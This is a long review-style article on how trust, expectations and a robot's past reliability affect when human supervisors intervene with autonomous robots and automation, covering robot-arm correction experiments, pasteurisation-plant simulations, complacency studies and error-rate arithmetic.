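# When people step in on autonomous robots: the effects of trust, expectations and past reliability

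## Supervising a robot: what counts as stepping in, and how it is measured

In supervised autonomy, a robot carries out a task by itself while a person watches and can step in. This saves effort only if the person leaves the robot alone most of the time, and it prevents accidents only if the person acts when the robot is about to fail. How people balance these two demands seems to depend on how often the robot has succeeded before, how far they trust it and what they believe it can do. Several studies find that people interrupt a trusted robot less, but one prominent experiment found that people corrected a more reliable robot sooner. These results may differ partly because the studies counted different things as stepping in.

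Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a simple form of supervision in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. In their laboratory task, 60 people each supervised a robot arm that had to place coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. The arm made 64 placements, sixteen each of circles, squares, triangles and rectangles. On each attempt it headed for the right hole, a hole of the wrong colour, or a spot on the workbench close to the right hole. The person could take hold of the arm at any point and push it elsewhere. The motors yielded to the push, and when the person let go, the arm planned a new path to the nearest hole.

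Participants believed that the arm was learning from their corrections and that their pay would rise with the number of successful placements. In fact, the researchers had fixed the arm's paths in advance and paid everyone the maximum. Because the paths were fixed, the researchers knew how each attempt would have ended if the person had done nothing.

### Three ways of stepping in

An intervention is any act by which a supervisor stops, corrects or takes over from a robot that is acting on its own. A correction is an intervention that changes the robot's motion so that the task succeeds. Someone supervising a robot arm that places shapes at work could intervene in three ways. They could place the next shape by hand before the arm begins, let the arm start and correct it on the way, as the participants did, or switch the autonomy off and do the rest of the batch themselves.

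Before an attempt, a person can judge the robot only by its record and by what they believe about robots of that kind. During an attempt, they can also see how it moves, which can outweigh the record within a second or two. For example, an arm carrying a red square towards the green hole is making a mistake, however well it has done so far. Switching the robot off involves a prediction about many future attempts, and somebody must then do the work instead.

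Researchers do not always distinguish these acts. Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 paper supplied much of the field's vocabulary, defined the "use" of automation as voluntarily turning it on or off. By that definition, an operator who leaves a machine running but nudges it every few seconds is still using it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), a review of measurement methods, uses "intervention" both for a takeover that lasts one interaction and for one that continues for a long period. "Fewer interventions" can therefore refer to different decisions in different experiments.

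Before deciding whether to step in, a supervisor also decides whether to watch. In the mathematical model in *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023), the person first chooses whether to monitor the robot, and only someone who is monitoring can see something unexpected and decide whether, and when, to stop it. So when nobody corrects a failure, the supervisor may have been looking elsewhere, or may have watched the whole motion and misjudged it. The first explanation is less likely for Wang and colleagues' arm, because supervising it was the participants' only assigned job, and much more likely in a car. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) gave people in a driving simulator a tablet with YouTube while the automation drove, and recorded how much they monitored separately from how often they took over.

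### Trust, reliance and reliability

The dominant definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help them reach their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. A person has no need to trust a robot that cannot fail, or one whose failure would have no consequences for them. Experimenters therefore put something at stake, usually money. Wang and colleagues promised a bonus for successful placements, and Ebinger and colleagues told drivers that half their pay for the study depended on how one of the drives went.

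Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the robot to act without stepping in. According to Lee and See, a person's beliefs about a machine shape their attitude towards it, and that attitude shapes their intentions, which they act on only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on.

A robot's reliability is the share of its attempts that succeed. Wang and colleagues call this "competency" and set it at 25% for half of their participants and 75% for the other half.

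Calibration is how well a person's trust matches the robot's reliability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the machine can do, and it can lead to misuse, or relying on the machine too much. In Lee and See's example, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of what the machine can do, and it can lead to disuse, or relying on the machine too little. Operators in paper mills, for example, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

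Lee and See add two refinements that apply directly to robots. One is resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes. A supervisor has poor resolution if they trust an arm that succeeds half the time almost as much as one that nearly always succeeds. The other is specificity. If an arm places circles well and rectangles badly, a supervisor with high functional specificity trusts it with the circles and watches the rectangles, while one with low specificity trusts it equally with both.

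That kind of discrimination depends on a mental model, which is a person's beliefs about what the robot can do, what it is trying to do and how it fails. A supervisor who thinks the arm confuses red with orange will pay attention to those two colours and relax for the others, while one who thinks it misses holes at random will watch everything. Both might well give the same answer if asked how much they trust the arm.

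Even a well-calibrated person, who knows that the arm fails one time in four, still has to work out whether a particular attempt will fail.

### Asking people and watching them

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it or by inferring it from what they do. Kohn and colleagues list sixteen types of self-report measure and nine types of behavioural measure. The behavioural measures include intervention, reliance and delegation (handing the machine a task one could do oneself). The most common method is a questionnaire that researchers write for their own study, often a single question. Custom questions are also common in robot research. In *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a systematic review of studies of human-robot interaction, 26.5% of the articles used them, and 23.5% combined several kinds of measure.

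The timing of a question about trust matters as much as its wording. Ebinger and colleagues asked drivers aloud, eight times in each drive, to rate their trust in the system at that moment from 1 to 7. Wang and colleagues gave their trust questionnaire once, after the last of the 64 placements. Repeated questions can detect a drop in trust after a failure, but they interrupt the task. A single rating at the end avoids the interruption but relies on the person's memory of the task.

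Behaviour has neither problem, since a computer can log every takeover as it happens. But the log is hard to interpret, because other factors change the number of interventions while trust stays the same. Kohn and colleagues point out that a busy operator may leave a machine alone because they have no attention to spare, and that people do more themselves when the risk is high. Self-confidence also matters, since someone who doubts their own ability to place the shape may not step in even if they also doubt the robot.

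How much people say they trust automation does not always match how they behave with it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and the behaviour, which they call dependence. The average correlation across people was quite low, so those who reported more trust did not necessarily depend on the automation more. In a separate set of experiments, where researchers deliberately varied reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found a mismatch in the other direction, with people's use of an aid's advice following its reliability while their trust ratings stayed flat. Some studies report close agreement, and *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* describes the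 relationship as generally positive, though its strength varies widely.

A low correlation across people is limited evidence, because one person's 5 on a seven-point scale may be another person's 6, and because the correlation does not show whether a fall in one person's trust makes that person step in more. It does mean that the two measures cannot be treated as interchangeable. A researcher who infers high trust from few interventions also cannot use the same data as evidence that trust reduces interventions, because the reasoning would be circular. Kohn and colleagues recommend pairing any behavioural measure with a more direct one, such as a questionnaire, and note that few studies do so.

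### How often and how early

Stepping in has two parts, how often people do it and how early. Frequency is the share of attempts in which they intervene. Timing is harder to define, and Wang and colleagues measure it in three ways.

The simplest measure of when a person steps in is the number of seconds from the start of the robot arm's motion to the first correction. This time depends on the arm's speed and the length of the path, so a second measure gives the fraction of the planned path left when the person took hold of the arm. A value of 0.15 means that the arm had covered 85% of the path.

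The third measure is based on how the arm has moved rather than on time. The motion so far makes some destinations more plausible than others, and an algorithm can turn this into a probability for each possible hole at each instant. Wang and colleagues compute how far these probabilities are from the correct destination using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A small value at the moment of correction means the person stepped in when the arm had strayed only slightly from a correct motion, while a large value means they waited for a plain error. The measure is useful because many algorithms that learn from corrections are built on the assumption that a person steps in once this divergence passes some threshold, and that the robot's past performance does not change that threshold.

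How often supervisors step in and how early they do so can vary independently. One supervisor might correct nearly every failure but only at the last moment, while another might correct only half of them but act immediately.

### The four error rates

A count of interventions doesn't show whether they were needed. To measure that, one has to compare whether the person stepped in with whether the robot would have failed, which gives four possible outcomes for each attempt. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, the same supervisor watches two robots for 64 attempts each. One robot would fail 16 times if left alone, and the other 48 times.

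| | Robot that succeeds 75% of the time | Robot that succeeds 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Going to fail, person corrected it | 14 | 42 |
| Going to fail, person left it alone | 2 | 6 |
| Going to succeed, person corrected it | 3 | 1 |
| Going to succeed, person left it alone | 45 | 15 |
| **Missed correction rate** | 2 of 16 = 12.5% | 6 of 48 = 12.5% |
| **Unnecessary correction rate** | 3 of 48 = 6.25% | 1 of 16 = 6.25% |
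| **False omission rate** | 2 of 47 = 4.3% | 6 of 21 = 28.6% |
| **False correction rate** | 3 of 17 = 17.6% | 1 of 43 = 2.3% |

The first two rates are the missed correction rate, which is the share of the robot's coming failures that the person did not correct, and the unnecessary correction rate, which is the share of its coming successes that the person corrected anyway. Together they describe how well the supervisor can tell coming failures from coming successes, and in the table this skill is the same for both robots.

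The other two rates group attempts by what the person did. The false omission rate is the share of the attempts left alone in which the robot was going to fail. The false correction rate is the share of the corrected attempts in which it was going to succeed. These are the rates that matter for a robot that learns from its supervisor, because the robot sees only the person's action and must guess what that action meant. If the learning algorithm treats the absence of a correction as approval, the robot learns from every false omission that a failure was correct. Wang and colleagues consider false omissions more harmful than false corrections, since an unnecessary correction still shows the robot an acceptable way to do the task.

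Although the supervisor is equally skilled with both robots, the false omission rate is almost seven times as high for the unreliable one. The reason is arithmetic. Write *f* for the robot's failure rate, *m* for the missed correction rate and *u* for the unnecessary correction rate. Then:

- false omission rate = *fm* / [*fm* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *u*)]
- false correction rate = (1 − *f*)*u* / [(1 − *f*)*u* + *f*(1 − *m*)]

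With *m* and *u* fixed, a higher *f* raises the false omission rate and lowers the false correction rate, because there are more failures to miss and fewer successes to interrupt. The same arithmetic applies to alarms. If the dangerous condition is rare, even a fairly accurate alarm will mostly give false warnings, and people stop using it. Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse of automation on designers' failure to take this into account.

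The number of interventions has the same weakness. The supervisor in the table steps in 17 times with the reliable robot and 43 times with the unreliable one, but is no more suspicious of the unreliable one. Finding that people intervene less with a better robot therefore doesn't by itself show anything about trust. Average timing can also mislead, because it covers only the attempts that the person corrected. Needless corrections make up 3 of the 17 interventions with the reliable robot and 1 of the 43 with the unreliable one. If people make needless corrections earlier in the motion than necessary ones, the average will be earlier for the reliable robot even though the supervisor treats both robots alike.

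The missed and unnecessary correction rates avoid the base-rate problem but have other drawbacks. With only 16 upcoming failures, one extra miss raises the missed correction rate by more than six percentage points. Both rates also require knowing what the robot would have done without the person. Wang and colleagues knew this because they had planned the paths, but in a workplace, once a person has moved the arm, there is usually no way to observe where it would have ended up. Of the four measures, only the false omission rate can be calculated directly from an ordinary log, because the attempts that people left alone ran to their end and either succeeded or failed.

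## What theories predict about stepping in

To explain when people step in, researchers have proposed that people consider how bad a failure would be, compare the robot's ability with their own, stop watching a robot that seldom fails, or judge the robot against what they expected of it. All of these explanations predict fewer interventions with a more reliable robot, if only because there is less to correct. But their predictions differ on how early people step in, how many failures they miss, and how often they interrupt a robot that was about to succeed.

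### Weighing the cost of a failure

Suppose a supervisor believes that a robot arm will succeed on its next attempt with probability *p*. Write *S* for the value of a success, *F* for the value of a failure and *I* for the value of stepping in. Leaving the arm alone is worth *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* on average, so a supervisor who wants the best average result should step in when

*p* < (*I* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

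If a success is worth +1, a failure −4 and stepping in 0, the threshold is 0.8. The supervisor should then take over from an arm they expect to succeed three times in four. If a failure were worth −1, the threshold would be 0.5, and they should leave the same arm alone. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* uses a similar expected-value method to decide whether a designer should assign failure detection to a person or a machine.

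A simple way for the supervisor to estimate *p* is to count outcomes, starting as if they had already seen one success and one failure, so that *p* is (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2). After three successes and one failure, *p* is 4/6, or 0.67, and the supervisor should step in. After four more successes, the record is seven successes and one failure, and *p* is 0.8, exactly at the threshold, where both choices are worth the same. After one more success, leaving the arm alone is the better choice. With these stakes, a supervisor at the threshold needs four successes to make up for each new failure.

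Once the arm is moving, the supervisor can combine its record with what they see. A threshold of 0.8 means leaving the arm alone as long as the odds of success are at least 4 to 1. Suppose the arm makes a movement that is twice as common in failed attempts as in successful ones, which halves the odds. For an arm that succeeds 95% of the time, the odds drop from 19 to 1 to 9.5 to 1, and the supervisor should let it continue. For an arm that succeeds 85% of the time, they drop from about 5.7 to 1 to about 2.8 to 1, and the supervisor should step in. The supervisor therefore waits for a clearer sign of failure with the better arm, so they correct it later, miss a larger share of its failures and interrupt a smaller share of its successes.

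This calculation leaves out the value of waiting. If a late correction works as well as an early one, even a supervisor who expects the arm to fail has a reason to watch a little longer, because they may not have to step in. Early corrections make more sense when a late correction is difficult or dangerous.

People probably don't calculate like this. Lee and See think such analyses give a useful standard for how much trust a machine deserves, but probably overstate people's capacity for calculation and understate the influence of emotion. Expert decision makers seldom compare all the alternatives. The rule could still roughly describe behaviour if people become warier after failures and when more is at stake.

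### Trust in the robot and confidence in oneself

The value of stepping in depends partly on how well the supervisor can do the job. If they would succeed with probability *q*, and the effort subtracts *c* from the value of the outcome, the threshold becomes *q* − *c* / (*S* − *F*). With the same stakes as before and *c* = 1, the threshold is 0.8 for a supervisor who never fails and 0.5 for one who succeeds only 70% of the time, so the second should tolerate a much less reliable robot.

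Lee and Moray proposed a psychological version of this comparison in the 1990s, based on people running a simulated pasteurisation plant. They suggested that operators compare their trust in the automatic controller with their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. Operators lean towards manual control when self-confidence is high and trust is low, and towards automation when the reverse is true. Lee and See describe a similar pattern among drivers using a navigation aid. The aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more in a city the drivers knew, where they were more confident of finding their own way.

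In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) argue that people decide whether to use a machine by comparing its perceived reliability with their own, and that its perceived reliability has no direct effect on their decision. This could explain why people sometimes don't use a machine more after it improves. If an operator believes they are right 85% of the time, they would still expect to do better alone than with an aid that has improved from 60% to 75%.

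People can also misjudge their own ability. Dzindolet and colleagues expect them to overestimate it, and describe experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs. After each answer, the students saw the answer of an automated detector. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would determine their reward on ten randomly chosen trials. Of those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate, 81% still chose their own answers. Overconfidence is probably not the whole explanation, since some participants felt that they ought to earn the reward themselves. The students also made this choice after the task was over, so it is a weak guide to whether people would interrupt a machine at work.

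Self-confidence may matter most when people can turn automation on and off themselves. According to *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*, a small body of research on this situation suggests that a combination of trust and self-confidence affects whether people use the automation, while its accuracy and the difficulty of the task do not. If so, a robot's past reliability would affect interventions only by changing people's trust in the robot or their confidence in themselves.

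Almost anyone can put a coloured shape into a matching hole, so self-confidence should vary little among people supervising a robot arm that does this. Differences in trust should therefore explain more of their behaviour. Self-confidence could vary widely among people supervising a robot at a job that takes years to learn.

Lee and Moray's comparison concerns switching between manual and automatic control, but it doesn't predict when someone will take hold of a robot arm during a single motion. Wang and colleagues made their own assumption about that timing, predicting before their experiment that people would trust a more competent robot more, tolerate larger deviations from it and so correct it later. They also expected people to miss more of the competent robot's failures, because a trusting supervisor would keep expecting it to recover until it was too late to help. They expected people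 to make more unnecessary corrections to an incompetent robot.

### What reliance lets people see

In Lee and See's model, a robot's performance shapes the supervisor's trust, trust shapes how much they rely on the robot, and reliance determines what they see of its performance. People who don't trust a machine are unlikely to use it, so they have little chance to discover that it works.

To trace this loop with the counting rule, suppose two supervisors each watch a robot arm succeed three times in a demonstration. Both now put its chance of success at 0.8 and let it make a fourth attempt. One sees a success, raises their estimate to 0.83 and keeps using the arm. The other sees a failure, lowers their estimate to 0.67 and does the work by hand from then on. Even if both arms succeed 90% of the time, the second supervisor won't find out. Four more successes would bring their estimate back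 to 0.8, but they no longer let the arm try.

Lee and See expect the feedback between trust and use to push people towards using automation all the time or not at all. A slight difference in initial trust may lead one person to switch a machine on and another to control it by hand. The first person's trust then grows, while the second's may decline. Two people can therefore treat the same robot very differently without either being unusually trusting or suspicious by nature.

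The loop's strength depends on what a person can observe without relying on the machine. Someone who ignores a device that highlights possible targets on a screen can still see whether it was right, but someone running a pump by hand can't see how well an automatic controller would have run it. An arm that a person corrects by hand falls in between, because the person sees the start of each motion but not where it would have ended. If they interrupt an attempt that would have succeeded, they may well believe they prevented a failure, and their distrust will seem justified.

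Trust also takes time to adjust to changes in a robot's performance. Lee and See model it with a first-order differential equation, in which a fault has its largest effect immediately and the remaining effect fades exponentially. A supervisor may therefore keep stepping in for some time after a robot has improved. An average over a whole session would then partly reflect the robot's earlier performance.

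### Watching less

A supervisor may also miss failures because they aren't looking. Researchers use the word complacency for reduced checking of a system that has seldom failed. As Lee and See describe it, people check a trusted machine less, notice fewer of its faults and so go on trusting it. Dzindolet and colleagues add a motive, comparing the operator to a team member who makes less effort when a more capable colleague seems likely to get the job done anyway.

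Zahedi and colleagues assume in their mathematical model that supervisors watch a robot less when they trust it more. In one demonstration, trust can be 0, 0.26, 0.51 or 0.76, and the chance that the supervisor watches is one minus that value, so it falls from 100% at the lowest level of trust to 24% at the highest. A supervisor who is watching stops an unexpected plan earlier if trust is low or the plan is more surprising. In the model, interventions therefore fall as trust rises, because supervisors watch less and tolerate more of what they see.

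Trust can have a large effect on errors even when a person's ability to judge the robot's motion stays the same. Suppose a person who is watching corrects 90% of the attempts that would fail and 5% of those that would succeed (these two figures are invented). At a trust level of 0.26, they watch 74% of the time, so they miss 33% of failures and needlessly correct 3.7% of successes. At 0.76, they watch 24% of the time, so they miss 78% of failures and needlessly correct 1.2% of successes.

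In the model, a supervisor's trust rises by a level if they didn't watch the robot but later find that it reached its goal, even if it followed a plan that would have alarmed them. If they watch it follow an unexpected plan, trust stays the same or falls. Zahedi and colleagues assume that the robot's knowledge of the task is correct, so it always succeeds when unwatched. They acknowledge that this won't always be true, and suggest that a robot whose knowledge is uncertain should penalize unobserved failures heavily and avoid gaining the supervisor's complete trust.

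Watching less can also be sensible. In Zahedi and colleagues' experiment, participants gained 100 points if the robot reached its goal and lost 200 if it didn't. Those who watched could stop the robot and receive 50 points, and those who didn't watch could earn an extra 100 by labelling images. A watcher who can't tell from the robot's movements how the attempt will end should stop it if its chance of success is below (50 + 200) / (100 + 200), or 0.83. But labelling images earns more points on average than watching once that chance is above 0.6, assuming that a watcher would stop every failure and that people kept their labelling points whatever the robot did. A participant who puts the chance at 0.7 should therefore leave the robot unwatched, even though they should stop it if they were watching and couldn't tell how the attempt would end. This means a high rate of missed failures doesn't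 prove that people trust the robot too much. Lee and See mention a similar proposal, that operators check at a rate that balances the time and effort of checking against the probability of a failure.

The link between trust and watching is an assumption in this model, and other researchers often assume it too. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, list reduced oversight among the behaviours from which researchers infer trust. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, expected railway signallers with less trust in a system that sets train routes to monitor more, intervene more and spend less time on things unrelated to signalling.

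If people miss failures mainly because they aren't paying attention, trust should have the strongest effect when they have something else to do and nearly no effect when watching the robot is their only task. Trust's effect on when people step in is less certain. Someone who looks up only now and then will tend to notice a bad motion late, but if trust affects only whether people watch an attempt at all, their corrections should come at the usual time.

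### High expectations

A good record may also make people less tolerant. Wang and colleagues suggested this after their results contradicted their trust-based predictions. In this account, people expect a lot of a competent robot and intervene at any sign that it may fall short, but they wait to correct an incompetent robot until it is clearly about to fail. They would therefore correct the competent robot earlier, miss fewer necessary corrections and make more unnecessary ones.

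A related idea is the "perfect automation schema", the belief that machines should not make mistakes. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, people estimated how many errors a source of advice would make in 200 trials. They expected about 14 from a machine (93% accuracy) and about 46 from another person, although they had been told that neither was perfect. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* links such high expectations to people paying too much attention to a machine's errors and losing trust more sharply than they would after a person's errors. The first failure may matter most. According to *Learning From the Slips of Others*, it strongly affects how people treat the machine afterwards, and errors stand out more in tasks that people find easy.

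However, high expectations may not be what makes people unforgiving. Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, developed a questionnaire that scores high expectations separately from "all-or-none" beliefs that a machine either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, the two scores were only weakly correlated, and only all-or-none beliefs significantly predicted a fall in trust after errors. But Balfe and colleagues cite research in which trust fell most among people who had expected more of the automation and were more inclined to trust it. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues (2023), in *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale*, later defined the perfect automation schema as high initial expectations combined with low forgiveness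 after a failure. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, note that more recent research has produced contradictory evidence about whether the schema exists.

Even if the schema exists, it doesn't explain why people would correct a more competent robot earlier. The schema is a belief about machines in general that people hold before they see a particular one work. Someone who believes that machines should never err should lose trust in a robot that fails one time in four, and lose more trust in one that fails three times in four. Explaining earlier corrections of the better robot requires assuming that people judge each robot against its own record.

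There may be a rational reason to do that. A small wobble is stronger evidence of trouble in an arm that normally moves smoothly. Suppose the arms that succeed 95% and 85% of the time both wobble in half of their failures, but the better arm wobbles in only 2% of its successes and the worse one in 40%. After a wobble, the better arm's chance of success drops to 43% and the worse arm's to 82%. Only the better arm falls below the 0.8 threshold, so the supervisor should correct it and leave the worse one alone. The expected-value rule therefore gives opposite predictions depending on whether a deviation is equally informative for both robots. A supervisor who has seen many successful motions may also have a clearer idea of what a normal one looks like.

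The expectation account and Zahedi and colleagues' model differ on what people do when a trusted robot surprises them. In the model, a trusting supervisor is less likely to stop the robot, because they suspect it has information about the task that they don't. In the expectation account, the supervisor steps in because the robot is doing worse than it should. Which of these happens may depend on whether the supervisor can check for themselves if the robot is making a mistake. They can easily believe that a robot has a good reason for taking an odd route through a building, but it is hard to think of one for carrying a red square towards a green hole.

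### Comparing the predictions

All four accounts usually predict fewer interventions with a more reliable robot, so timing and the two error rates distinguish them better. The table shows what each account predicts for the more reliable of two robots when the task, the stakes and the supervisor's skill are the same. The predictions for the expected-value rule also assume that a given deviation is equally informative for both robots.

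| Account | Number of interventions | Timing of corrections | Missed correction rate | Unnecessary correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Fewer | Later | Higher | Lower |
| Trust against self-confidence | Fewer, if trust comes to exceed self-confidence | Later, if trust makes people more tolerant | Higher | Lower |
| Attention | Fewer | Later or unchanged | Higher, mainly when people have other tasks | Lower |
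| Expectation violation | Usually fewer, because there are fewer failures | Earlier | Lower | Higher |

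## Experiments with automated plants, monitoring displays and cars

Much of the evidence on trust and past reliability comes from simulated factories, on-screen aids and automated cars rather than robots. Researchers can set how often these systems fail, and can measure how much people say they trust them separately from how much they rely on them. In these experiments, trust and reliance often changed by different amounts, and sometimes in opposite directions.

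### Faults in a simulated milk plant

From the late 1980s, Muir and Moray, and later Lee and Moray, studied people running a simulated plant that pasteurised milk. Milk flowed from a vat through a heater. Milk that came out between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counted as finished product. Cooler milk went back to the vat, and hotter milk burned and was wasted. Operators could set the pump's flow rate by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and could switch at any time. Intervening therefore meant taking over a continuing process, possibly for a long time, rather than correcting a single action.

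Muir and Moray (1996) gave an automated plant's pump various faults. The pump could deliver the correct flow, miss it by a constant amount, or miss it by a varying amount. Its display could show the true flow or misreport it in the same two ways. Trust fell at any sign of incompetence, even when the fault did not affect the plant's output, and varying faults reduced trust more than constant ones. People tended to use the automation when they trusted it and take manual control when they distrusted it. However, the experiment had only six participants, all male engineering students. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) reports that they left the pump on automatic only about 12% of the time.

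In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) reported four experiments with a similar plant that had three automatic controllers. In the first, both brief and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. Later summaries differ on whether trust returned to its earlier level.

The second experiment tested whether operators take manual control when their self-confidence exceeds their trust. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's general preference for manual or automatic control explained 61% to 87% of the variation in how much they used the three controllers. The third experiment gave similar results with different faults. These results are better evidence than a correlation across people, because the model uses data from the same operators over time. But such models also predict behaviour from recent behaviour,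 so part of the fit may come from operators staying in the mode they were already using. In the fourth experiment, operators checked automation more often when they didn't trust it, as the attention account predicts.

Jieun Lee repeated Muir and Moray's experiment twice, with a different group of 12 Japanese students each time. The analysis left out three people from the first group and two from the second because they let the plant crash. The first group left the pump on automatic for 64% of the time and the second for 27%. Across all the ratings, the correlation between trust and time on automatic was 0.31 in the first repeat and 0.09 in the second.

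Even the higher correlation is hard to interpret. The 324 ratings behind it came from nine people, and three participants used only manual control throughout while three used only automatic. The correlation may therefore partly reflect higher ratings from people who always use automation, rather than a loss of trust causing people to take over. The participants also had no bonus at stake, unlike those in the original experiment.

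FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the published version of the first repeat as a failure. The results differed mainly on what trust consists of. In the original, people's early trust depended most on faith that the pump would cope with future situations, while in the repeat it depended on whether they could count on the pump to do its job. The failure to replicate therefore doesn't show that trust has no effect on manual control.

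The repeats also suggest that people judge a machine by the faults they can see. In the first repeat, an erratic display reduced average trust from 83 to 75 out of 100, while faults in the pumping had no clear overall effect on trust. In the second one, a pump that constantly delivered too much reduced the share of milk successfully pasteurised from about 90% to 84%, but overall trust did not change significantly. An erratic display again reduced trust, although it had no significant effect on output.

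The second repeat gave only weak support to the theory that operators' use of automation depends on how their trust compares with their self-confidence. Operators left the pump on automatic 31% of the time when they rated their trust above their self-confidence, and 25% of the time when they rated their self-confidence higher. In the eight cases where the two ratings were equal, they used automatic control least, at 18% of the time. That doesn't fit the theory, but eight cases are too few to be strong evidence against it.

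### Steady reliability and missed failures

The best-known evidence for complacency comes from experiments that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993. In a simple flight simulation, participants kept a marker on target and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They also had to catch any engine faults that the automation missed. They caught far fewer of these faults when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When they only had to monitor the gauges, they detected the faults well in both cases.

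This supports the prediction that people miss failures mainly when something else needs their attention, because the participants could recognise faults well when they had nothing else to do. But the main comparison was between steady and changing reliability, so the experiment doesn't directly show that people miss a larger share of failures when a machine is right 95% of the time than when it is right 75%. Changes in reliability may have reminded people that the automation needed checking.

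Lower trust doesn't always make people more attentive either. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, people monitored automation at two levels of reliability. Their average trust rating was 2.93 with the less reliable automation, compared with 3.38 overall, but they reported about as much mind wandering at both levels. This seems to conflict with John Lee's finding that operators checked untrusted controllers more often. Both results could hold if people look more often at a machine they don't trust without thinking about it any harder.

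### How reliable an aid has to be

Some automation is so unreliable that people would do better without it. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined the results of earlier experiments on diagnostic aids, which tell people whether something is wrong, and estimated that this happens when reliability is below about 70%. That figure is an average across tasks, so it won't hold for every aid.

Among aids whose reliability stays the same over time, people usually trust the more reliable ones more. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, the average trust rating was 3.14 for high-reliability advice and 2.30 for low-reliability advice. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, people trusted a model that was right 90% of the time more than one that was right 60% of the time. Behaviour can follow the same pattern. In *Effects of Trust,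 Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, people followed the more accurate of two aids more than the less accurate one, which they trusted less than they trusted themselves.

A robot that is learning or wearing out will change while people use it. Three papers from Dalhousie University in Canada report experiments on how people respond to such changes. In each experiment, participants saw an image made up of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and had to decide which colour was more common. An automated aid recommended an answer. Participants completed six blocks of 50 trials, and in most groups the aid's reliability rose or fell by ten percentage points from one block to the next. Participants rated their trust every ten trials.

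The experiments differed in when people saw the advice and whether they got feedback afterwards. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) showed participants the advice before the image and never told them whether they or the aid had been right. Holland and colleagues asked people for an answer first, then showed the advice and let them change it. They measured dependence as the share of disagreements in which a person switched to the aid's answer. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told people the correct answer after every trial.

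| Experiment | Aid's reliability | People | Reported trust | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | Rose from 50% to 100% | 53 | Fell steadily | Accuracy rose |
| Rittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | Fell from 100% to 50% | 45 | Started higher, then fell after a delay | Accuracy fell |
| Rittenberg and colleagues, second experiment | Rose from 70% to 100% by the fourth block, then stayed there | 49 | Rose for four blocks, then levelled off | Accuracy varied between 80% and 85% |
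| Holland and colleagues | Rose or fell between 50% and 100% | 80 | No significant change | Dependence moved slightly with reliability |
| Holland and Neyedli | Rose or fell between 50% and 100%, with feedback | 80 | No significant change, but higher throughout if the aid started out reliable | Accuracy followed reliability |

The most surprising result is that trust fell while the aid was improving. This may be partly because failures affect trust more than successes do. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 trials of a memory task with an automated aid, and the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. If a failure lowers trust three times as much as a success raises it, for example, trust will fall whenever the aid is right less than 75% of the time. This roughly fits an earlier experiment that Rittenberg and colleagues describe, in which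 trust declined steadily with an aid that was 70% reliable but not with one that was 80% or 90% reliable.

However, this can't explain why trust didn't recover in the last block, when the aid made no mistakes. In *most people dont trust automation*, a Dalhousie University blog post about the study, the researchers suggest that people decided early that the aid was not worth considering and stopped checking whether it was right. Without feedback, they couldn't easily discover that it had improved. But lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation, because trust also failed to follow reliability when Holland and Neyedli provided feedback.

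Starting at 70% reliability seems to have helped, so Rittenberg and colleagues recommended that automation reach about that level before people begin using it. The evidence for this is mixed. In the first block, people trusted the 70% reliable aid less than the other group trusted the 50% reliable one, so they had not simply noticed that it was better. The researchers also recruited the 70% group separately instead of randomly assigning people to the two starting levels.

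Holland and Neyedli found that the starting point had a more lasting effect. Two groups saw the same six levels of reliability in opposite orders, and the group that began with a reliable aid trusted it more throughout. But their statistical test appears to treat repeated ratings by one person as if they came from different people, which would make the difference look more certain than it is. Holland and colleagues found no such difference between groups.

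People's behaviour also did not always match their trust. Those whose aid improved from 50% to 100% became more accurate while reporting less trust, so they were probably using advice that they said they distrusted. Those whose aid started at 70% grew to trust it more, but they were right only 80% to 85% of the time even when it was perfect, which means they rejected correct advice on at least 15% of trials.

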